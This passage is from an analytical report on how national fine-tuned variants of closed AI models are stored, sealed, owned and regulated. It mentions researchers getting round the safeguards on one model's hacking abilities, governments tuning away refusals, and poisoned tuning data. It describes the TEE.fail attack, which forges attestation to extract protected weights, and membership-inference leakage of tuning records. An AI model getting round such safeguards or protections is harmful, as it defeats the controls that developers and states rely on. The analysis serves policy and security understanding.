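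Amazon and Microsoft sell other companies' models through their clouds, which puts a third party between the developer and the customer. Google sells its own Gemini models, so it is both the developer and the cloud company. The cloud company's service documentation generally covers storage and access in some detail but leaves legal ownership of the tuned weights to the contract.

On Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, custom models are "managed and stored by AWS", according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Security best practices to consider while fine-tuning models in Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of a January 2025 AWS article, places the tuned weights in "the model provider AWS account". Despite the name, AWS staff run these accounts and model providers such as Anthropic cannot enter them, according to AWS's general Bedrock documentation. A developer can therefore own the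 base model and have no way to read the tuned version.

AWS encrypts each custom model with one of its own keys unless the customer supplies one. To do so, the customer creates a key in AWS's key service and gives Bedrock permission to use it. Bedrock then gets a second key from the key service and encrypts the weights with it. Whenever Bedrock needs the model, it must send a request to the key service to unlock the second key. AWS can log these requests for the customer to inspect. If the customer withdraws permission, Bedrock can no longer open the model.

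The customer then has the key but no copy of the file, which AWS stores and can open only with the customer's permission. This would let a government veto running the variant without ever seeing the developer's weights. It would not keep the variant secret from AWS, because a processor has to work on decrypted numbers, so the weights are readable to the machine running the model while it answers questions.

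Microsoft describes tuned models on its Azure cloud as "encrypted at rest (when not deployed for inferencing)" (inferencing means running a model). A tuned model is available only to the customer whose data was used to tune it, and that customer can delete it at any time. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment, with no connection to the services OpenAI operates, and doesn't pass customers' prompts or training data to OpenAI. Under Microsoft's 2024 rules for pay-as-you-go models in Azure's wider catalogue, a tuned model "can't be downloaded" (*Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*).

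Microsoft also tests tuned models for harmful answers and marks them as deployable or not deployable. Anthropic itself changed what Claude Gov refuses, but if a foreign ministry tuned away the same refusals in a national variant on Azure, Microsoft might not run it.

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains that the customer picks the region where the tuned Gemini model will run and the size of its adapter. The customer can also supply a key that encrypts everything the tuning job creates, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*. An older white paper, Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023), gives a rare account of how such a service works internally. Google kept each customer's adapter in a storage area reserved for that customer. The protection against access by Google's own employees was procedural, since they could enter if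 they had a business reason, such as fixing an outage, and the system logged their visits.

Deletion can fail for ordinary technical reasons. *About supervised fine tuning for Gemini models*, an unofficial copy of Google's documentation from the time of Gemini 2.0, lists as a known issue that customers couldn't delete a tuned Gemini model from Google's model registry. Google may well have fixed this since. A customer with its own encryption key can do better by destroying the key, which makes every copy encrypted under it useless, including backups the customer doesn't know about. Destroying the key doesn't affect a copy that someone made while the weights were decrypted.

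### Stargate UAE

Using a data centre abroad adds another party, the owner of the building. In May 2025 G42, OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, SoftBank and Cisco announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster inside a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 builds it, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, NVIDIA supplies the processors and Cisco supplies the network, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) reports that G42 also pays for the buildings. UAE Preferred, a promotional site, names Khazna Data Centers as the developer and describes the computing power as meant for American companies. The US government was closely involved in the agreement, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

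None of the partners appears to have announced which weights will be stored there, who will hold the keys to them, or whether they will include an Emirati variant. The partners' roles suggest that OpenAI is the most likely to be able to read its own weights, because whoever operates a cluster normally administers its machines. Oracle's access would depend on how the two companies split that work. G42 would presumably control physical access, power and cooling, so it could stop a model from running. Its employees could reach the machines without having a login to any of them. Whether they could read the weights would depend on how the operators encrypt the weights in use and how well that encryption resists physical tampering.

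The Emirati government may need only the ability to run a model. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said at the launch that every government agency in the country would be able to connect its data to the most advanced models. To do that, an agency must be able to run a model, but it doesn't need to read or store the weights.

*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the UAE is also changing its physical plan from a single campus to a network of smaller, hardened sites, after Iran named the campus as a target. A dispersed cluster is harder to destroy with one strike, but it has more entrances to guard, and any site that serves a model by itself needs the weights on its own machines. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts.

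### Sealed systems on the customer's premises

Google will put Gemini on machines it doesn't own, in buildings it doesn't control, through a product called Google Distributed Cloud. The product comes in a connected version and an air-gapped version with no link to the internet. SC Media reports that early users of on-premises Gemini include three Singaporean government bodies: GovTech Singapore, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency.

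Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says that, for the connected version, the customer buys and maintains the server while Google supplies and manages the software. The server must match Google's exact specification, including eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and a Google technician installs the software on site. Google then keeps checking over the internet that nobody has tampered with the software. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines that contain the model shut down until it returns, according to Google Cloud. The customer stores the weights and can unplug the server, but Google can also stop the model from running.

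An air-gapped machine can't report to Google every half-hour, so its protection has to be built in. Cirrascale, an American company, offers Gemini on such machines in its own data centres or its customers' buildings. Dave Driggers, who runs the company, described the protection in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The model is held only in volatile memory, so it is lost when the power goes off. Tampering shuts the machine down and leaves a marker, and the machine then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Customers who never allow an outside connection get a new version of Gemini on a new server, and Cirrascale wipes the old server.

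Driggers's description leaves unclear how a machine with no network gets the weights back after a power cut. Either someone brings them in, or an encrypted copy stays on a disk and only the readable copy is lost. Google's specification for the connected server includes six large drives for the data of the virtual machines that serve Gemini, and these would have plenty of room for an encrypted copy. In either case, the description is accurate about whether the weights can be read, but the building may still contain an encrypted copy when the power is off.

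Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, last modified in April 2026, are unusually explicit about ownership. They define a "Fine-Tuned Google Model" as one that a customer makes by retraining a Google model on its own data. Google owns all the intellectual property in it, but "Customer will have sole access to use Fine-Tuned Google Models", and Google may not access or use one without the customer's permission, even after the contract ends. When the contract ends, the customer must stop using Google's models and delete them from its systems. A government that fine-tuned a model would therefore have to erase it, and nobody would then have a copy.

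Google treats adapters differently. It "does not assert any ownership rights" in an adapter that the customer creates with its own data, to the extent that the adapter contains no earlier Google intellectual property. This is weaker than assigning the adapter to the customer. The definitions of an adapter and a fine-tuned Google model also overlap. Tuning Gemini on Google's ordinary cloud produces an adapter, so the result of the same job could count as either a customer's adapter, which Google doesn't claim, or a fine-tuned Google model, which it owns. *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, a Japanese commentary on Google's general cloud terms, reproduces the same clauses on adapters and sole access from the 2024 terms. A government that cares about ownership should have its variant's category written into the contract.

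The same terms make the customer a custodian. It must keep access logs, lock the rooms, track storage media, tell Google promptly about any breach, and restrict access to people who need it to deploy or maintain the service. Google's rules for Gemini itself are stricter. Customers may use the generative models only through an interface that Google operates and "may not download any part of such models".

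A sealed national variant is still mostly hypothetical. When Google announced on-premises Gemini in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025), it recommended document retrieval as a way of "eliminating the need for fine tuning". Google lists only the general Gemini 2.5 Flash for the connected version, although NVIDIA announced in May 2026 that Gemini 3.0 was in preview on newer Dell servers.

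### How confidential computing keeps a custodian from reading

The technique behind these sealed systems is confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but they have to be decrypted in working memory before a processor can use them. As Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, explains, several layers of software can reach that memory, including the operating system, the software that divides one server among several users, and the host's administrative tools. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory too and blocks access from outside a protected virtual machine. The usual sequence runs as follows:

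1. The developer encrypts the weights $\theta$ with a key $k$ and puts only the encrypted file, $C = \mathrm{Enc}_k(\theta)$, on the customer's machine. The developer keeps $k$.
2. The customer's machine starts a protected virtual machine. The processor computes a hash of the software that it loads, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The processor puts the hash in a report and signs it with a secret key that belongs to that chip and that the manufacturer has certified. The GPUs produce signed reports of their own. This step is called remote attestation.
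4. The developer's server checks the signatures and compares the hash with the one for the approved software. If everything matches, it sends $k$ in a form that only the protected virtual machine can open.
5. The virtual machine decrypts $C$ inside the protected memory, loads the weights on to the GPUs over an encrypted connection and starts answering questions.

An administrator who looks at the memory from outside sees only encrypted data. The encryption can also hide a ministry's questions from whoever runs the server.

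The scheme's security depends almost entirely on the signature in step 3. Someone who extracts the chip's signing key can write a convincing report for a protected machine that doesn't exist, receive $k$, and decrypt the weights on an unprotected machine. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix showed that this was practical, in an attack they named TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000 and fitted it between a memory module and the motherboard of a server with modern DDR5 memory. The processors they studied always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so the team could learn secrets by recording the encrypted traffic, including keys that Intel's chips use for attestation. The team used those keys to forge reports and showed that the forgeries also undermined NVIDIA's protection for GPUs.

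Intel and AMD answered that they hadn't designed the technology to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for a guarded commercial data centre, where the customer wants protection from remote hackers and prying administrators. It is unsuitable for a server in a ministry's basement, where the party that might want to extract the weights owns the building. Google's connected server uses DDR5 memory and relies on Intel's attestation service, so it broadly resembles the systems that the TEE.fail team attacked. The team didn't attack Google's product, though, and Google may have defences that it hasn't described.

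Attestation identifies the software that is running but can't show that it is free of bugs, and a flaw in the approved program could leak the weights from protected memory. An air gap makes this worse in one respect, because the developer can't remotely send an urgent fix or withdraw a key.

VentureBeat's conclusion that even physical possession of the appliance gives no access to the model is too strong. The seal should stop a curious administrator, and most criminals would lack the necessary skill and time alone with the hardware. But a national intelligence service could have months of access to a server on its own soil, so a developer deciding whether to put a frontier model there should assume that extraction is possible. The seal still makes reading the weights a deliberate and expensive act that a government would find hard to explain as an accident.

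### Weights under licence

A model on a customer's premises is sealed only if the customer can't access the decrypted weights. Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era* reports that Dell's on-premises line includes Mistral's platform. The line will also include models from SpaceXAI, whose weights NVIDIA says confidential computing will protect.

Mistral, a French developer, and Cohere, a Canadian one, have built much of their business on letting customers run models themselves. Mistral didn't publish the weights of Mistral Medium 3 when it released the model in May 2025, but it let businesses run the model on their own hardware, with as few as four GPUs, and offered to continue its training on their data. Cohere installs its models inside customers' private networks, including isolated ones. Either company could supply a national variant of a closed model this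 way. Their contracts with governments are generally confidential, so the terms on ownership, copying and deletion are unknown. A supplier can make copying harder by packaging the weights with its software, but a determined customer who controls a machine with unprotected memory can still read them.

The state can then store, read, run, retrain and delete the variant, though it usually doesn't own the base model. Nobody abroad can switch the variant off. Of the five arrangements, only this one gives a government a model that would keep working through a serious dispute with the developer or the developer's home country. The developer has to rely on a licence, which can limit the number of copies and require their deletion when it ends. But the developer can't check a classified network for a forgotten backup, and even if it learned of one, suing a government would be slow.

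The state also has to guard the file, and few ministries have someone who could spend as much time on this as Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. He told VentureBeat in 2023 that he probably spent almost half his time protecting the file that held Claude's weights.

### When the state owns the adapter and the developer owns the base

Split ownership is the least useful arrangement for a government, though it looks the most attractive. Suppose a state trains an adapter on its own archive under a contract that makes it the adapter's outright owner, while the developer owns the base model. The state can't run the adapter without the base, and the developer may not run the national variant without the state's consent, so neither can lawfully use the variant alone.

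The state and the developer can run a national variant together. In the design described in Google's 2023 white paper, the service fetched the customer's adapter when a question arrived and applied it to the shared base model only for that answer. If the state controls the adapter's encryption key, it can shut down the variant by withdrawing the key. The developer can also shut it down by declining to serve the base model.

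These vetoes are unequal. A developer that loses the adapter can still sell its frontier model to everyone else, but a state that loses access to the base can't use its adapter. This can happen even without a dispute, when the developer retires an old model. When OpenAI shut down its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, customers who had fine-tuned them had to tune a newer model to continue. Any Icelandic version from Miðeind's early experiment would have stopped working too. The texts, corrections and test questions behind an adapter can be reused with the next base, so a state should take more care to keep those than to own the adapter. It should also ask for a guaranteed service life for the base.

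The developer also has more power to read the weights than the state does. While the variant answers a question, the base and the adapter are both decrypted on the developer's machines. The developer could copy the adapter and merge it into the base, and the merged model would run without the state's key. Only the contract forbids this. The state cannot do the same because it never sees the base.

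Confidential computing could give the developer and the state more equal control. The developer would keep the key to the base and the state the key to the adapter, and each would release its key only to a protected virtual machine running software that both had approved. If the protection held, neither could read the other's file or the combined model, and either could stop the variant by refusing its key the next time it started. Google's *Trusted Space codelab* describes a simpler version, in which a fictional company distrusts the operator of its AI service. The company encrypts its employees' questions with a key it manages, so that only the protected environment can decrypt them. With a national variant, the developer and the state would still have to decide where to put the server, because whoever has the hardware has the best chance of breaking the protection.

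Merging can also undo the split in ownership. If a developer merges a heavily used national adapter into the base model to speed up responses, a single file holds both parties' contributions. Under definitions like Google's, that file would probably count as a fine-tuned Google model, which Google owns. A state that had negotiated ownership of its adapter could then find its civil servants using a model it didn't own. The contract should either forbid merging or specify who owns the merged file.

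## How the law classes a national variant

A contract can settle which party owns a variant, but not either party's duties to regulators. The two legal questions that come up whenever a developer makes a variant for another country are whether sending the weights there is an export that needs a licence, and which party has the legal duties of the model's developer (the "provider" in European law). The table gives the position in early December 2026, with a withdrawn American rule for comparison.

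| Legal system | Sending weights abroad | Foreign use through a service | Who answers for the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, AI Diffusion Rule (2025, withdrawn) | Licence needed above $10^{26}$ operations | Free | Outside the rule |
| US federal law now | No general licence rule for weights, but officials can impose one on a single company by letter | Free in the past, though officials restricted it in June 2026 | No general rule |
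| California and New York | Outside these laws | Outside these laws | The company that trained the frontier model |
| China, draft of October 2026 | Licence for restricted models, ban for some others | Free | Outside the draft |
| European Union | Outside the AI Act | Free | The original developer, unless a customer retrains the model on a huge scale |

A national variant usually has the same legal class as its base model, because most of the laws classify a model by the computation used to train it, and national fine-tuning uses very little. Where the weights go and who receives them matter much more than the fine-tuning.

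### The American rule that counted fine-tuning

The United States has issued one general licence requirement for model weights, and withdrew it before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule added an entry called 4E091 to the American control list. The entry covered the "parameters" (any values learned in training) of closed models that had taken $10^{26}$ or more arithmetic operations to train.

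The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to prevent theft and diversion of model weights. It put no new restrictions on using models through apps or programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send questions to a model over the internet.

BIS counted later training, including fine-tuning, towards the threshold:

$$C_{\text{base}} + C_{\text{tuning}} \geq 10^{26}$$

A variant of a controlled model was therefore controlled too, however lightly the developer had tuned it. The rule also covered foreign models trained on chips subject to American controls, and fine-tuning or compressing such a model on other hardware didn't exempt it. Published weights were exempt, and they stayed exempt after private retraining that used up to $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or more for the largest models. A government could have tuned an open model as much as it was likely to want without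 losing the exemption.

Read literally, the entry covered a national adapter, because an adapter consists of values learned in training a model that has passed the threshold. But an adapter without its base model posed little of the risk that BIS was trying to prevent. A small distilled model would probably have fallen outside the entry, because BIS counted training operations but not the work of collecting the training data.

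The treatment of a national variant would have depended heavily on the country. BIS intended to approve licences for 18 favoured destinations, including Japan and Britain, and refuse them for the rest, including Iceland, Estonia, Chile, Singapore and the UAE. But a company headquartered in the United States or a favoured destination could keep weights in most other countries without a licence if it met BIS's security conditions.

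OpenAI could therefore have stored an Emirati variant in Abu Dhabi on machines it controlled, but giving the same file to G42 would have required a licence that BIS expected to refuse. A sealed Google server in a Singaporean government building would have been a harder case, because the customer stores weights that it isn't supposed to be able to read.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before the compliance date. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as repealed, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, developers don't currently need a 4E091 licence.

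### The June 2026 order

A year later the Commerce Department went further than the Diffusion Rule had, but only for Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company that it needed a licence to export or re-export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, or to transfer them within a foreign country. The requirement also covered use by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

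Lutnick sent an "is-informed" letter, which the government uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Mayer Brown links the letter to a warning from an American company that researchers had found a way round the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters (2026).

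On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The department ended the whole order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Fox Business could not establish why the officials had changed their minds (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

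The order restricted sending or taking a model out of the United States, which would include shipping its weights. It also restricted "release" of the model to foreign nationals, and Lutnick applied that to people who only typed questions and read answers. Mayer Brown says this was the first time the department had treated access to a model as an export. Because the order covered access, Anthropic had to withdraw the models even though no weights needed to cross a border.

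It is doubtful that the department had the power to do this. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think BIS lacks that authority now. Harvard Law Review adds that in a 2016 rule BIS declined to treat merely potential access to a technology as a release.

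The department's best argument is that a foreign laboratory with ordinary access could distil the model and so acquire some of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Export rules on release to foreigners inside the United States cover source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work back from object code to source code.

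That comparison seems right for ordinary use, since a civil servant who asks a chatbot about tax law isn't distilling it. It is weaker for someone who sends millions of questions to train a competitor, but a worldwide ban on foreign users is a very broad way to stop that person.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal authority plausible, though he finds the facts murky. He calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving a foreign national access to them is probably a release. The government's case is therefore strongest when a variant's weights go abroad and weakest when a foreign ministry only uses the variant remotely.

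An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The order lasted less than three weeks, so a court may never have to rule on whether it was lawful.

### What applies to American developers now

Model weights no longer have their own licence requirement, but general export law still applies to them. A developer needs permission to send weights to embargoed countries or barred buyers. Section 744.22 of the export regulations, one of the two provisions that Lutnick cited, also restricts supplies to military intelligence users in certain countries. Under a general exception, sending or storing technology abroad in properly encrypted form need not count as an export if nobody else gets the means to decrypt it. This exception helps a developer that keeps an encrypted backup overseas, but it helps much less with a working national variant because the weights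 can't stay encrypted while the model is in use.

The more serious uncertainty is that the department could send another letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). The government can also restrict releases through informal requests. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that it was limiting a new release to trusted partners at the government's request.

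An order like the one in June would stop any national adapter that relied on the withdrawn base. A merged variant on a ministry's own unsealed hardware would keep running, though the developer might need a licence to send an update. The effect on a merged variant in the developer's cloud is harder to predict, because Lutnick's letter identified the models by name. It is debatable whether "Claude Fable 5" includes a version of Fable 5 with different weights, though a cautious company would assume that it does.

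The same department also promotes AI exports. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (Fudan University, 2026) describes how the department's International Trade Administration invited groups of American companies in March 2026 to propose "full-stack" packages for foreign buyers under the American AI Exports Program. The July 2025 executive order that set up the programme lists AI models among the parts of a package, along with chips, data systems, security measures and applications. A consortium could presumably offer a model tuned for the buyer, but the department does not appear to have said how it would treat one. The order also leaves export controls in force, so a place in the programme wouldn't by itself license anyone to ship weights.

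### China's draft

China has proposed the distinction that American officials abandoned in June. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the national list of banned and restricted exports, and took comments until 15 November.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) describes criteria for large models that combine a model's size with the source of its data. China would ban the export of models trained on its "core data", a legal category for the data that matters most to national security. It would restrict models trained on "important data", the next category down. It would also restrict the core technology of any model that took at least $10^{26}$ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

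A commerce ministry spokesman explained how to apply the list in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Restricted technology counts as exported when it moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is therefore an export. Letting foreigners use it through an API, an app or a website is not, and neither is running a lightweight version on a user's own device. If a Chinese company installs the model on a cloud it owns abroad, the ministry considers the risk more manageable and would grant a licence automatically.

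Suppose Baidu tuned ERNIE 5.0, a closed model that by 荣's account has more than 2 trillion parameters, for another country's ministry. If the ministry used the variant over the internet from servers in China, Baidu wouldn't need a licence. If Baidu ran it from its own data centre near the ministry, it could expect an automatic licence. If the ministry wanted the weights on its own machines, Baidu would have to apply for an ordinary licence and might not get it. Tuning on the foreign state's own archives wouldn't trigger the data criteria, which concern Chinese data. But Baidu couldn't export a model of any size that it had tuned for Beijing on core data.

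The draft would regulate open models much more lightly. It excludes technology already in the public domain and would grant automatic licences to future open releases. A foreign government that wants Chinese weights on its own premises can therefore simply take an open model and tune it at home. The ministry also promised easier terms for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China initiated.

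For now, until the final list takes effect, a company must register before it exports any of the listed technologies. The ministry counts licensing Chinese technology for use abroad as an export. A state-affiliated account announced on 22 October that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

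### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act has no export rule for model weights. The EU controls sensitive exports through a separate regulation on dual-use goods, whose 2025 control list had no entry for weights. The Act does have detailed rules on who counts as the provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document the model. If the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above $10^{25}$ training operations, the provider must also assess its dangers and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

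When the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result is legally still the same model, even if another company does the work on the developer's behalf, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). If OpenAI fine-tunes one of its models for Estonian schools, OpenAI is the provider of the Estonian version.

A customer that does its own tuning can become a provider, but only if it changes the model a great deal. Guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July set the threshold for tuning at one third of the computation used to train the original model. The Commission uses computation as a proxy for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A customer that reached the threshold would have a provider's duties only for its modification.

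To see how high the line is, take a model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning the weights it uses for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to run the model and four to work out how each weight should change. Suppose a ministry tunes the model on 10 billion tokens, as in the Armenian experiment:

$$C_{\text{tuning}} \approx 6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{10} = 6 \times 10^{21}$$

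If the original training took $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the ministry becomes a provider above

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 5 \times 10^{25} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{25}$$

The tuning uses about 0.04 per cent of that. The ministry would have to train on about 28 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, far more text than exists in most national languages. Training only an adapter takes about a third less computation, because the frozen weights don't need updating.

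Developers of closed models often keep their training computation secret, so a ministry may not know its threshold. For a customer that can't estimate the original figure, Freshfields describes a fallback of one third of $10^{25}$ for models with systemic risk. That is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, still more than 500 times what the ministry used in this example. For other models the fallback is one third of $10^{23}$, which a ministry could reach by tuning a model of the same size on 56 billion tokens.

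The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly treats customers who become providers as exceptions. This is sensible for a small company that adapts a model to answer customer complaints, but the Commission's threshold doesn't measure how much a model's behaviour changes. A government could change the values a model expresses, as Czolgowski and Iyasele did, or weaken its refusals, while staying far below the threshold. If the government did the tuning itself, it wouldn't become the model's provider, and the original developer could reasonably say that it hadn't made the change.

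The Act covers some of this gap by placing separate duties on a company or ministry that builds a product on the model. It calls such a product an AI system. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the original developer keeps the duties for the model, unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, and the company that builds on it is responsible for the system. The duties for a system depend on its purpose. They are extensive for a tool that decides on welfare claims but fairly light for a general chatbot, through which a government's political slant would probably reach most people.

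The Commission's guidelines don't bind the EU's courts, so a judge could still decide that a change was significant even if it took little compute. The Act also does not apply to systems exclusively for military, defence or national security use, so it would not cover a European equivalent of Claude Gov.

### California and New York

American states have come closer than Congress to specifying who must protect a frontier model's weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That total includes fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original run, as BIS's did in 2025, so OpenAI can't escape the law by calling a national version a new model trained with little computation. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computation itself, so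 a ministry that fine-tunes the model with $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations doesn't qualify.

SB 53 would not cover the model in the European example, since its $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations are only half the threshold. The ministry's tuning raises the total only to $5.0006 \times 10^{25}$. Tuning alone could take a variant over the threshold only if its base model were already very close to it.

Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes and transfers by outsiders or their own staff. The legislature set no minimum standard of security and did not define "unreleased". A developer that supplied a variant's weights to a foreign ministry under licence could therefore argue that it had released them, though the weights would hardly be public if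 only one customer held them.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must list the languages the model supports and its intended uses. If a national version counted as substantially modified, the developer could have to disclose at least its existence. A developer that had only added an adapter for a dialect would have a good argument that its version didn't count.

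The incident rules require developers to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a national variant and no one was hurt, those rules wouldn't require the developer to report the theft, even if it found out the next day.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law by covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, and by making the theft of weights reportable when it clearly increased the risk of serious harm, even if no one had yet been injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the amended act largely follows California's definitions, including how they count fine-tuning. It gives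 large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

Both laws put the duty to protect weights on the company that trained the model. Storing the variant does not by itself give a cloud company or a foreign ministry a duty under either law, so the developer has to impose security through its contract.

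## National data inside the tuned weights

Export rules and frontier-AI laws mostly concern the developer's capability, but a national variant can also contain the state's own information. A government that wants a model to do more than write its language correctly may offer material that no developer can collect from the internet, such as court files, health records, administrative correspondence or unpublished archives. These records are among the most distinctive things a state can contribute, but training on them can leave pieces of them in the weights. No developer appears to have announced a closed national variant trained on such records.

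In a merged variant, $\theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta$, the base weights hold the developer's secret, and the fine-tuning update $\Delta$ may hold some of the state's. Anyone who copies the file gets both. A foreign intelligence service that has no use for the model itself might still want the file for what it reveals about the archive.

A thief who wants the developer's full capability has to copy the weights, but a single answer can be enough to reveal a patient's diagnosis. Guarding the machines that hold the weights therefore protects the developer better than the state, because anyone allowed to question the model might extract the state's data. Access also can't be set user by user within the weights. A document library can show a tax file only to tax inspectors, while a model trained on that file might repeat it to any official who asks in the right way.

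The developer also takes a risk when it accepts a state's data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model behave worse.

### How much of the tuning data a model can reproduce

A text is extractable if some prompt makes the model generate it with high probability. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, count a text as memorised during fine-tuning if it is extractable and appears in the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on court records has therefore memorised a particular defendant's file if it can complete that file, but not if it has only learned how judgments usually begin.

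Wang and Li fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, on scientific papers from 2023, which GPT-2 could not have seen before. Each model went through the data ten times. To study repetition, they kept the size of the dataset fixed but filled it with fewer distinct texts, each appearing up to 20 times. They then had each model write 1,000 samples from an almost empty prompt and used plagiarism-detection software to compare the samples with the training papers.

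Under full fine-tuning, copying rose with both repetition and model size. When each text appeared 20 times, so that the smallest model saw it 200 times in all, the software flagged paraphrased copying in more than half the samples. With LoRA adapters of rank 16, the rate stayed close to zero at every model size and repetition level. Wang and Li also used a looser test that scores similarity of meaning, where 0.8 usually marks a close match. Most LoRA samples scored only about 0.4 to 0.5 against the nearest training text. The adapters did slightly worse than full fine-tuning at the task itself.

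Repetition is a particular problem for government data because the same person or confidential fact may appear in a dozen different files, even after a clerk removes the duplicates.

The near-zero result is encouraging, but the attack was weak. Wang and Li let the models write freely, whereas someone looking for a particular person would prompt them with a name, a date of birth and the first line of the file. Membership inference is more sensitive. It tests only whether a given record was in the training data, but revealing that alone can be damaging if the data came from a psychiatric hospital.

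*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on a set of news articles. The table gives the share of training records that the attack identified when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of other records.

| Model | Weights | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 82.6% | 1.5% |
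| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Adapters again leak far less, but here their leakage rises with model size, while Wang and Li found no such rise. The two results use different measures, and it can be possible to detect that a text was in a model's training data long before the model can reproduce it. Llama 2 also differs from GPT-2 in more than size. Still, since leakage rises across all three models, these results are a poor basis for assuming that an adapter on a frontier model would leak almost nothing.

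The amount of training also affects memorisation. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) tracks a 3-billion-weight Llama model during tuning on data in which texts appeared ten times. Stopping early reduced memorisation with both LoRA and full tuning. At similar accuracy, the LoRA version had memorised less throughout, and its best accuracy was slightly higher. The task probably matters too, since earlier research summarised by Wang and Li found more memorisation in models tuned for dialogue and summarising than in those tuned to classify or translate. A general national assistant is therefore likely to memorise more than a tool that routes letters.

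Countries whose languages need full fine-tuning or a large adapter may be the most exposed. A rank-128 adapter has eight times as many parameters for storing tuning data as a rank-16 adapter. Developers could test for leakage before release by planting invented records in the tuning data and trying to extract them from the tuned model.

### Differential privacy and what it costs

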